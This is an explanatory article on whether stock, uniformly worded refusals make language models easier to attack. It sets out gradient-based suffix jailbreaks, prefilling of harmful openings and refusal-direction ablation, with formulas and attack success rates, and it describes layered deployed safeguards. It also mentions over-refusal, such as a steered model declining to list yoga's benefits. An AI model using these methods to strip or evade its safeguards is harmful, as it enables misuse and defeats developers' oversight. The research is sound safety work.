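# Whether uniform refusals make language models easier to attack

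## How models learn to refuse and how refusals are attacked

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these programs further to make chat assistants, and part of that training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal. Many models refuse in a few set phrases. For example, one model might answer requests for a forged prescription, a way into a neighbour's email and a defamatory article about a politician with the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't help with that." Another might decline the forgery because taking medicine without a doctor is dangerous, decline the break-in because the account belongs to somebody else, and decline the defamatory article but offer to write fair criticism instead. The first model uses a stock refusal, a phrase repeated across many different requests, which an attacker can predict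 word for word. The question here is whether that predictability makes the model easier to attack, and the answer depends on how a model produces a refusal.

### How a model writes an answer

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens so far. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. For example, if the three tokens of an opening have probabilities 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the model produces that opening about 85% of the time.

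A decoding method then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same answer unless small numerical differences in the hardware change the result. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. If "Sorry" has probability 0.6 as the first token, greedy decoding will produce it every time and plain sampling about six times in ten. A model can therefore look uniform under greedy decoding even though other openings have 40% of the probability.

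Decoding settings can change whether a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models, twenty times each, at four temperatures. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Even under greedy decoding, 5 to 12% of prompts changed verdict between runs, which Larsen attributes to hardware and to noise in the model that judged the answers. At the highest temperature, 13 to 24% changed verdict, but full compliance was lowest, perhaps because the answers became less coherent.

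The first tokens of an answer affect the rest of it far more than later tokens do, because the model continues from the text it has already written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started each answer with a short apology and refusal and let the model write the rest, that share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models tend to continue a refusal because, in ordinary writing, people who begin by declining seldom go on to comply, and the models learned that pattern in training.

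The opening tokens of an answer can also steer a safety-tuned model toward harmful content. When Qi and colleagues started such models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

### How safety tuning teaches a refusal

Safety tuning is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers do it in two main ways, usually one after the other.

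In supervised tuning, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a written refusal, and adjusts the model's weights to make that refusal more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(token | request and preceding tokens) over the tokens of the refusal. If the people who write the examples favour one phrase, training makes that phrase in particular more probable.

In preference training, the model produces answers, and human raters or another model compare them. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, either by first learning a separate reward from the comparisons or by using the comparisons directly. Human raters still take part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs.

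According to Qi and colleagues, supervised training and preference training both rarely teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People writing supervised examples wouldn't naturally start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse, so the data hardly ever includes such cases. In preference training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful start, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow. A model can therefore do well in either kind of training by changing little more than the first few tokens of its responses.

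To test whether real models had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared safety-tuned models with their base versions at each token of harmful answers. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the models' probability distributions differed, and found a much larger gap over the first few tokens than later. Undoing the safety tuning also changed the distribution over the earliest tokens most. This took only a brief round of training on harmful examples, which raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) extends the diagnosis to most current safety tuning methods, although it relies heavily on earlier measurements, including those of Qi's group.

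Developers have since trained models to give responses other than flat refusals. In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports progress both in answering unsafe requests safely and in refusing fewer harmless ones.

### Attacks that change the prompt

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand. In 2023 researchers automated the search for jailbreaks with the gradient-based prompt attack, one of two kinds of attack that matter for this question.

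Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it stood and looked for extra tokens to add to the prompt. Their objective was to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Formally, they minimised

L = −log p(agreeing opening | prompt with added tokens),

which reaches its lowest value, zero, when the model is certain to open that way. The gradient of L, which shows how L would respond to small changes in the input, guided the choice of tokens. The objective leaves the rest of the answer open. It relies on the momentum of the first tokens to carry the model into the harmful content.

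Researchers measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of attempted harmful requests that the model answers under the attack. On Vicuna, an open model, Zou and colleagues succeeded with 99 requests out of 100. Prompts built on open models also worked on commercial models whose gradients the researchers could not see. The success rate was up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but 2.1% on Claude.

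Those numbers are from 2023, and later results have been more mixed. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the attack on a model with 20 billion parameters, which resisted it better than smaller models did but was still vulnerable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) ran it on three models and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged about 0.28, while two larger Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba stayed below 0.05 even on the requests that the attack had been fitted to. The Qwen models produced the agreeable opening that the attack was designed to elicit, but followed it with something unrelated, such as fitness tips, instead of the harmful answer. Controlling the first tokens is therefore powerful but not always enough for an attack to succeed.

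L does not include the wording of the refusal. The attack raises the probability of an affirmative response, and refusals of any wording become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. If a stock refusal phrase helps an attacker, it must do so indirectly.

### Attacks that change the model

The other kind of attack alters the model's internal computation instead of the prompt. It requires access to the weights, so outsiders can use it on openly released models but not on Claude or GPT.

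As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token, and each layer reads that vector and adds to it. These vectors are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

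r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

There is one such vector for each layer and token position the researchers examined. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts while least affecting other behaviour.

Direction ablation, also called abliteration, removes this direction from every activation. Write r̂ for r scaled to length one. The product r̂ᵀx measures how much of an activation x lies along r̂, and ablation subtracts exactly that part:

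x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

In two dimensions, if r̂ points along the horizontal axis and x is (3, 4), then x′ is (0, 4). The projection leaves everything at right angles to the refusal direction unchanged. Applying the same projection once to the weight matrices that write into the activations has an identical effect and makes the change permanent.

Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse mainly from supervised examples and others through preference training. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused fewer and gave more unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga might be dangerous. That removing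 the direction reduced refusals and adding it produced them is evidence that it causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

On a separate benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the researchers compared ablation with other attacks, including the gradient-based prompt attack fitted to each request separately. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In every column but the last, the models ran with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation.

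| Model | No attack | Gradient-based prompt attack | Direction ablation | Direction ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | not tested | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama-2 rows only partly support the claim in the paper's title. With the system prompt in place, the 70B model kept refusing almost everything after the researchers removed its supposed single refusal direction. They concluded that the content of the system prompt alone did not explain this. An attacker who holds the weights can drop the system prompt, so the last column matters most for security.

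Ablation had little effect on the models' other abilities. For the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction, while scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

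Attack prompts can suppress the same refusal direction that ablation removes. Arditi and colleagues found that one successful attack prompt on one small model reduced the direction's activation on harmful requests to about the level seen with harmless ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found broader evidence in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which covered four models and used 10,000 attack prompts for each of two models. Added text that worked on many requests tended to push activations away from the refusal direction, and requests that initially activated the direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Shifts perpendicular to the direction also correlated with success, so prompt attacks do more than suppress it.

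### Refusals in deployed systems

All the models in the table ran without the additional safeguards that commercial systems use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals as one layer of protection, alongside separate classifiers and after-the-fact detection of misuse. The trained layer still matters in that system. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

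Anthropic screens cybersecurity traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations and flags suspicious conversations, and a separate guard model then helps determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model answers the flagged request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current pair still share one underlying model, and that added safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. An attacker who gets past the wording of a refusal in such a system has defeated only one of several safeguards.

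### Three meanings of "uniform"

People who call refusals uniform may have any of three properties in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

The most visible kind of uniformity is lexical uniformity, where a model begins its answers to different requests with the same words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to their harmful instructions with one of two phrases 96.1% of the time, and that a Gemma 7B chat model used a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

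Concentration for a single prompt describes how a model spreads its probability over possible openings to one request, which is separate from how similar its refusals are across requests. A model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.4 on every request and divide the rest equally among six other refusal openings. Under greedy decoding, its refusals would all start the same way, but an attacker who suppressed "Sorry" would still face the other six openings. Another model might tailor its opening to each request and give that opening a probability of 0.99. Its refusals would look varied across requests, but an attacker working on any one request would have a single opening to target.

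Direction ablation exploits another kind of uniformity, a shared signal in the activations. Arditi and colleagues computed r from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer, so the formula doesn't involve the wording of refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that the signal separating harmful from harmless content was strongest at the formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and far weaker in the tokens of the answer. The weights behind refusal also seem to cluster. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted parts of safety-tuned models into their untuned counterparts, for two pairs of models. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, brought back at least 2.7 times as much refusal as the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and a block in the middle of the network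 mattered most.

A model could phrase every refusal differently and still route them all through one direction. But training on one repeated phrase might help create this narrow signal, which would link wording to geometry. Researchers can check this with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads, weighted by the amount of spread along each.

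## How uniform refusals are and how that is measured

To find out whether repeated wording matters, researchers need to measure how repetitive a model's refusals are. They have used several measures, and the same refusals can look uniform on one and varied on another.

### Counting openings across prompts

The simplest measure of uniformity is the top share, which is the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening. If opening k occurs cₖ times in N refusals, its share is fₖ = cₖ/N, and the top share is the largest fₖ. Some researchers add up the two or three largest shares instead. Others count the distinct openings, which gives an opening used once the same weight as one used a thousand times.

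First-token entropy takes every share into account. Let fₖ now stand for the share of refusals that begin with token k. Then

H = −Σ fₖ log₂ fₖ,

measured in bits. H is zero when every refusal starts with the same token, and log₂ m when m tokens are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of openings, meaning the number of equally common openings that would have the same entropy.

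Suppose a model produces 80 refusals, and no two different openings share a first token. In a single-opening set, all 80 refusals start the same way. In an even set, the model uses eight openings ten times each. In a lopsided set, it uses one opening 60 times and ten others twice each.

| Measure | Single-opening set | Even set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common opening | 100% | 12.5% | 75% |
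| Share of the three most common | 100% | 37.5% | 80% |
| Distinct openings | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| First-token entropy | 0 bits | 3 bits | 1.64 bits |
| Effective number of openings | 1 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Stable rank of first tokens | 1 | 8 | 1.33 |

The lopsided set has the most distinct openings, so it ranks as the most varied by that measure, even though a single opening accounts for three quarters of its refusals. The number of distinct openings also tends to grow with sample size, because larger samples include more rare openings. Entropy is less misleading, but the top share is closest to what matters to an attacker with a single target phrase.

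The last row of the table applies stable rank to words instead of activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, builds a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, and puts a 1 in the column of the token that starts each refusal. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Each row contains a single 1, so columns for different tokens never overlap, and the squared singular values are the counts cₖ. The stable rank is therefore N/max cₖ, or one divided by the top share. It gives no more information about wording than the top share does, but researchers can compute the same quantity for gradients and activations and see whether the values move together.

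All of these measures depend on how much of the refusal counts as its opening. A model that alternated between refusals that begin "I cannot" and "I apologize" would have two different two-word openings but a first-token entropy of zero, because both start with the token "I".

### Spread for a single prompt

The measures so far pool refusals to many prompts. For one prompt x, the corresponding quantity is the entropy of the model's own distribution over the first token of its answer:

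H(x) = −Σ p(k | x) log₂ p(k | x).

One answer per prompt cannot reveal this number. A researcher needs either the model's probabilities or many answers to the same prompt.

When a model samples its answers, the entropy across prompts equals the average single-prompt entropy plus the information that the prompt carries about the first token. The pooled counts in the even set, for example, could arise in two ways. The model might choose at random among eight openings on every prompt, so that the average single-prompt entropy is 3 bits and the prompt carries no information about the first token. Or it might use one fixed opening for each of eight kinds of request, so that the single-prompt entropy is zero and all 3 bits come from the prompts.

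This relation does not hold under greedy decoding. The model described earlier, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4 and six other openings 0.1 each, has a single-prompt entropy of 2.52 bits, but the pooled entropy of its greedy refusals is zero.

### Openings in real models

Early safety-tuned models opened nearly all their refusals the same way. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with one of two phrases, and a Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% with a single phrase. All three phrases begin with "I", so the stable rank of the first tokens can be at most about 1.04 for Llama and 1.03 for Gemma. Refusals could still be long after the stock opening, as in one 325-token answer from Llama. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Claude 3, with three phrases accounting for 93% of its refusals.

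Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) provide counts for somewhat newer models in *From Threat to Tool*, which studies an attack that detects an emerging refusal and steers the model away from it. They ran three open models on 2,000 harmful prompts and listed the ten most frequent five-word openings among each model's safe answers (the paper calls the words "tokens"). The table adds up their counts.

| Model | Most common opening | Top three | Top ten | Top ten as a share of 2,000 |
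|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 249 | 675 | 1,119 | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 192 | 349 | 701 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 240 | 383 | 576 | 29% |

The percentages in the last column are minimums. Chae and colleagues counted only safe answers but did not state how many there were, so the right denominator is probably smaller than the full 2,000 answers. This matters most for Mistral, which gave harmful answers about 27% of the time on the benchmarks in the same paper. If it did the same here, its top ten openings would account for about 48% of its safe answers, not 35%. Some of the openings also aren't refusals. Mistral's most common one introduces a caveat, which could lead into a refusal or ordinary advice.

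The length of the opening matters even more. Llama's most common five-word opening accounts for only 12% of the 2,000 prompts, but all ten of its listed openings begin with the same two words, so that two-word opening accounts for at least 56%. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 figures therefore do not show that refusals became more varied between the two generations, because Qi and colleagues counted two-word openings and Chae and colleagues counted five-word openings.

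Some newer models seem to rely less on stock refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified how they declined. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of those 144 bare refusals, 72% were identical, so one sentence made up about two-thirds of all its refusals. Llama 3.1 8B also relied on a template, and 77% of its refusals were bare. By contrast, only 9% of GPT-5.3's refusals and 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's came without a reason.

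Over the same period, refusals also became much less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0 to 4%. This change in style does not measure lexical uniformity, because a model that stops apologising may open every refusal with some other fixed phrase. Even if it gives a different reason each time, it may introduce them all in the same way.

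Refusal openings remain predictable enough for a decoding method to rely on them. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep models refusing at high temperatures, and tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Google's Gemma 4. Their method starts an answer with greedy decoding and compares its opening with a list of known refusal openings. If the opening matches one, the user receives the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the method discards the draft and samples a new answer.

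At temperature 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the method of Howard and colleagues, which uses a short list of refusal openings, preserved 98.3%. The list itself identified a smaller share, since most of the refusals it missed would have survived the sampling anyway. If the missed refusals survived at the average rate, the list identified roughly four refusals in five. If they were less likely than average to survive, it identified more. The list worked partly because the researchers added openings that they had collected from each model separately. Still, a short list was enough to identify most refusals, even in models released in 2026.

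### Training data compared with model output

A model's refusals may be uniform because it learned from uniform examples. Labunets compared the openings of refusals in WildJailbreak, a safety dataset that pairs harmful prompts with answers, with those of a trained one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct. Labunets selected nine sets of 80 prompts, all of which the model refused. The dataset's refusals all began with the same token in the least varied set and with sixteen different tokens in the most varied. The stable rank in the most varied set could be as high as 16, if each token began five refusals.

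As the sets became more varied, the stable rank of the first tokens of the dataset's refusals rose sharply. Across the wider sets, the model's own refusals to the same prompts had a much lower stable rank, and mostly opened in a few ways. This is the most direct sign that refusals lose diversity between the data and the model, because both sets of refusals answer the same requests.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Labunets chose the sets for their variety, so a random sample of the dataset would probably be more uniform and closer to the model's refusals. The comparison also covers only one small model. And the gap shows that training reduced variety only if the model learned from answers as varied as these. If most of its refusal training used more repetitive examples, its refusals may be as varied as the ones it learned from.

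### Where the uniformity comes from

Repetitive training examples are the most obvious possible cause of uniform refusals. Developers can save effort by having an existing safety-tuned model write the safe answers, but that model's stock phrases then end up in the data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice for the data used to train guard models, the separate classifiers that judge whether text is harmful. In one such dataset, WildGuardMix, half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and the most frequent refusal expressions include the familiar apology and statement of inability. By contrast, many of the 5,200 synthetic safe answers added to another dataset, Aegis2, explain the harm or redirect the conversation instead of refusing flatly.

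Guard models only read refusals, so these datasets are indirect evidence about how chat models are trained. But the chat-model data in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also used a boilerplate refusal statement followed by a reason. To test whether the boilerplate mattered, the researchers replaced it with fifteen handwritten alternatives, in tones from formal to sympathetic, and kept the reasons unchanged. Varied openings are therefore easy to add to training data, although Labunets's comparison suggests that a model may not reproduce all the variety.

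An experiment on adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks and teaches it to refuse them, shows how far a template refusal can narrow the range of a model's answers. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) compares two training methods. The existing one, distributional adversarial training, raises the probability of a template refusal and lowers that of a harmful answer. The paper's own method uses no template. It trains the model under attack to match the probabilities that a copy of the model assigns when given the original request. The researchers then sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests, without any attack, and counted the different answers each model gave.

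| Starting model | Measure | Original | After template training | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distinct answers | 99,699 | 268 | 99,981 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Most common answer | 0.03% | 99.66% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distinct answers | 67,289 | 161 | 72,999 |
| Llama 3 8B | Most common answer | 2.37% | 99.74% | 4.75% |

These counts are of whole answers, including the occasional harmful one. Answers that differ by one word near the end count as distinct, so the original models could have given tens of thousands of distinct answers that mostly opened alike. After template training, the openings must also be uniform, because when a single complete answer makes up more than 99% of the output, at least that share of answers open the same way.

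Akhondzadeh and colleagues also measured refusal probabilities directly by scoring a fixed collection of refusals under each model. For Qwen, template training raised the log-probability of the model's own stock refusal by an average of 4.03 per token compared with the original model. It lowered that of other, generic refusals by 45.5 per token, making them practically impossible. Self-distillation raised the log-probabilities of the stock and generic refusals by 1.04 and 0.75 per token, respectively.

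The narrowing was also hard to reverse. When the researchers applied self-distillation to the Qwen model that had already gone through template training, the model gave only 77 distinct answers, because the copy it learned from could not supply the variety it had lost. The template is not the only difference between the two methods, since template training also directly penalises harmful answers. Ordinary safety tuning mixes refusals with large amounts of other data, so it probably narrows a model less.

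Grading rules can have a similar effect without a template. In preference training, a developer may score answers with a model that follows written rules. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) lists properties for a grader to check in each kind of response. For a flat refusal, the rules require a short apology and a clear statement that the model can't comply. They prohibit threats and discourage references to safety policy. For a gentler refusal, such as an answer to someone in distress, the apology must acknowledge the person's feelings.

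These rules do not prescribe exact words, but there are a limited number of short ways to apologise and then decline, and the rules do not encourage variety. GPT-4o's most common refusal contains only an apology and a statement declining the request, which is consistent with the rules but does not prove that they produced it.

Preference training can then turn a slight advantage for one wording into near-exclusive use. A common form of it maximises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting distribution p. The ideal solution is

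p′(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with two refusals that are equally likely, and the grader scores them 1.0 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the better-scoring refusal ends up with 88% of the probability. With β = 0.05, it gets 98%. If the grader scored them equally, each would keep its 50%. The objective itself doesn't demand uniformity, but it magnifies any consistent taste in the grader, even when the two refusals are equally safe.

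Studies of other tasks confirm that post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text, can greatly reduce diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. One line of models was trained on the reasoning of two teacher models and lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised tuning. Another line, trained on examples from a broader range of sources, lost 38% of it in supervised tuning and another 23% of it in preference training. Both finished with little more than a third of the original diversity. Models that skipped those two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

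Those results support the idea that narrow training data narrows the output, but none of the 15 tasks, which included summarising, coding, mathematics and story writing, measured refusals. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the answers lost diversity of meaning, while their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so. On story writing, a measure of lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. With refusals, a developer wants the meaning to stay the same, and the open question is whether the wording does too. The closest parallel is the final reinforcement learning stage, which made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, but the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, whereas a stock refusal repeats across different prompts.

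Greedy decoding may explain part of the uniformity in studies that collect one greedy answer per prompt. It cannot explain the collapse under template training, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues observed in sampled answers. Greedy decoding can also hide answers that do not refuse, as well as other wordings of a refusal. Howard and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt at temperature 2. Among the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, 14.5 to 38.2%, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that did not refuse.

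## Three views on whether uniform wording matters

Researchers disagree about how uniformly worded refusals affect a model's security. The weakness view is that they give attackers an easy target. The protection view is that a standard refusal is harmless or even makes a model safer. The symptom view is that repeated wording is a by-product of how models learn to refuse, and that changing the words would not fix the real faults.

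### Uniformity as a weakness

The weakness view rests on two arguments, one about attacks on the prompt and one about attacks on the weights. The first comes from *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack designed to make refusals less likely as well as making agreement more likely.

1. Harmful answers differ from request to request, while refusals are "more constrained and predictable".
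2. An automated attack needs an objective written in advance, which is easier to write for a small, known set of texts.
3. A model that is kept from refusing will usually answer.

Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with its stock refusal 90% of the time, some other refusal 6% of the time and a harmful answer 4% of the time. If an attack cuts the stock refusal to 1% and the other two grow in proportion, the model gives a harmful answer about 40% of the time. If the stock refusal had started at 30% and the other refusals at 66%, the same attack would have raised harmful answers only from 4% to just under 6%. The attacker could add the other refusals to the attack's objective, but would first have to know what they are.

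The third premise is the weakest. The probability that refusals lose could go to irrelevant text instead of a harmful answer. Similarly, the Qwen models described earlier began their responses agreeably and then offered fitness tips.

The argument about weights starts from a hypothesis of Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They suggest that brief, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signature in the activations, which an attacker can easily find and remove. Labunets supplies a mechanism:

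1. Training on a refusal pulls the model's activations toward a vector that belongs to the refusal's first token.
2. If most refusals begin with the same token, training pulls the activations for most harmful prompts the same way, and refusal comes to depend on very few directions.
3. An attacker can disable much of such a refusal mechanism by removing a single direction.

The first premise follows from the training loss. For a refusal that begins with token r, the loss on that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to the last layer's activation is

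g = Wp − w_r.

Here w_r is the vector that the output layer assigns to token r, and Wp is the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and therefore toward w_r. If 80 refusals all begin with the same token, all 80 gradients contain the same w_r, whereas if they use eight first tokens equally often, each token's vector serves as w_r in only ten.

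The second premise does not follow from this formula alone. The Wp term must also not cancel the shared pull, and the concentration must persist as the gradient passes back to the middle layers, where ablation works best. Labunets tests these conditions and concedes that varied refusals alone are "unlikely a complete defense".

If the weakness view is right, varied refusals will make a model harder to attack even if nothing else about it changes. The benefit should be largest against attacks that make known refusals less likely, and smaller against those that only make agreement more likely. More varied first tokens should also raise the stable rank of the activations and allow more refusals to survive direction ablation.

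Some training methods already use varied refusals. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) tuned a Mistral model on 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts and drew each target answer at random from 20 refusal templates "to avoid overfitting to any single refusal pattern". They were comparing ways to choose the prompts and used the same templates throughout, so their experiment cannot show whether the variety helped. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model's weights so that it refuses chosen categories of requests, also takes its target refusals from a pool of templates.

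The 20 templates are also less varied than their number suggests, because 17 begin with "I" and the other three with "That". With uniform sampling, the most common first token has an expected share of 85%. This gives a stable rank of about 1.2, compared with 20 if every template began with a different token. If Labunets is right that the first token matters most, this recipe mostly varies later tokens, which matter less.

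### Uniformity as harmless or protective

*Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* makes the opposite recommendation, that developers should standardise refusals. It argues from a correlation across nine models, in which more uniform refusals went with higher refusal rates, and from fine-tuning models toward a chosen refusal pattern. It doesn't explain why uniformity would make a model safer, but a case can be built for it:

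1. When every harmful example has the same target refusal, each one reinforces the same lesson, and the model learns it more firmly.
2. A firmly learned refusal has a probability close to one, so random sampling or a reworded request is less likely to displace it.
3. A standard refusal behaves consistently, which makes it easier to test and to recognise automatically.
4. A standard refusal tells an attacker only that the request failed, while a tailored one may reveal which part of the request caused the refusal.

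The gradient formula that supports the weakness view also supports the first of these premises. Suppose, as an idealisation, that each training example pulls with a force of one, and that different first tokens pull at right angles to each other. Eighty examples with the same first token add up to a pull of 80, while eighty examples divided equally among eight first tokens add up to √(8 × 10²), or about 28. Training on a single first token therefore pulls almost three times as hard, but in only one direction. A stock refusal could therefore be both harder to override with a prompt and easier to remove from the weights.

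Recent defence designs still include standard refusals. In *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier reads the model's activations and judges how risky a request is. If it is confident that the request is harmful, the system returns a fixed refusal, which Fang and colleagues justify by "ensuring consistency and preventing information leakage". Because the system inserts this wording, rather than the model generating it as a learned response, an attacker gains nothing by making the model less likely to produce it and has to fool the classifier instead.

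A weaker form of the protection view holds that uniformity is harmless, because attackers can work around varied refusals as easily as fixed ones, for instance by collecting a few hundred refusals and targeting the common ones. It predicts that models trained on fixed and varied refusals will be equally vulnerable once the attacker has done this. The stronger form predicts that a model trained on a fixed refusal will decline more harmful requests, including under attack, than one trained on the same number of examples with varied refusals.

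### Uniformity as a symptom

On the symptom view, a model can fail to refuse for two reasons that have little to do with its wording. It may be unable to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer, and its refusals may all depend on one internal mechanism.

1. A base model will usually continue a refusal that someone else has started, in whatever words.
2. Safety tuning therefore has little to teach beyond the opening, and the model learns to start refusals but not to return to one later.
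3. Inside the model, refusal depends on so few components that disabling one of them can be enough to stop it.
4. New wording corrects neither fault.

The base-model experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the first premise. All five refusal openings they tried worked. Even with the least effective one, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers only 16.4% of the time and Gemma-7B 14.1%. No particular phrase was necessary, although a bare apology left several times as many harmful answers as an apology followed by a statement of inability. Qi and colleagues also think that rigid openings, though they look trivial, help make the shortcut possible, so even on this view stock refusals play some causal role.

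*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the second premise. Training applies the same loss, −log p, at every token of a refusal, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Raising that token's score reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − p. If the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.05, the rate is 0.95 and training has a strong effect. If the probability is 0.99, the rate is 0.01 and training changes almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model predicts every later token with probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than a constant times √(2ε).

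Real models are less certain than the proof assumes. In the Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, ε is about 0.5 and the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. They say their measurements support a softer version of the assumption. Based on the argument, they propose training models to return to refusing from any point in an answer.

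For the third premise, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that traced safety behaviour to 50 attention heads in Llama models, attributed over 90% of the causal effect to as few as 5% of neurons, and in one case bypassed a model's safeguards through a single neuron. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such refusal "fail-open", meaning that when one part fails, the model complies. They accept that several features contribute to refusal, but argue that these are not real backups if removing one disables refusal. They want several independent mechanisms, each able to produce a refusal when the others fail.

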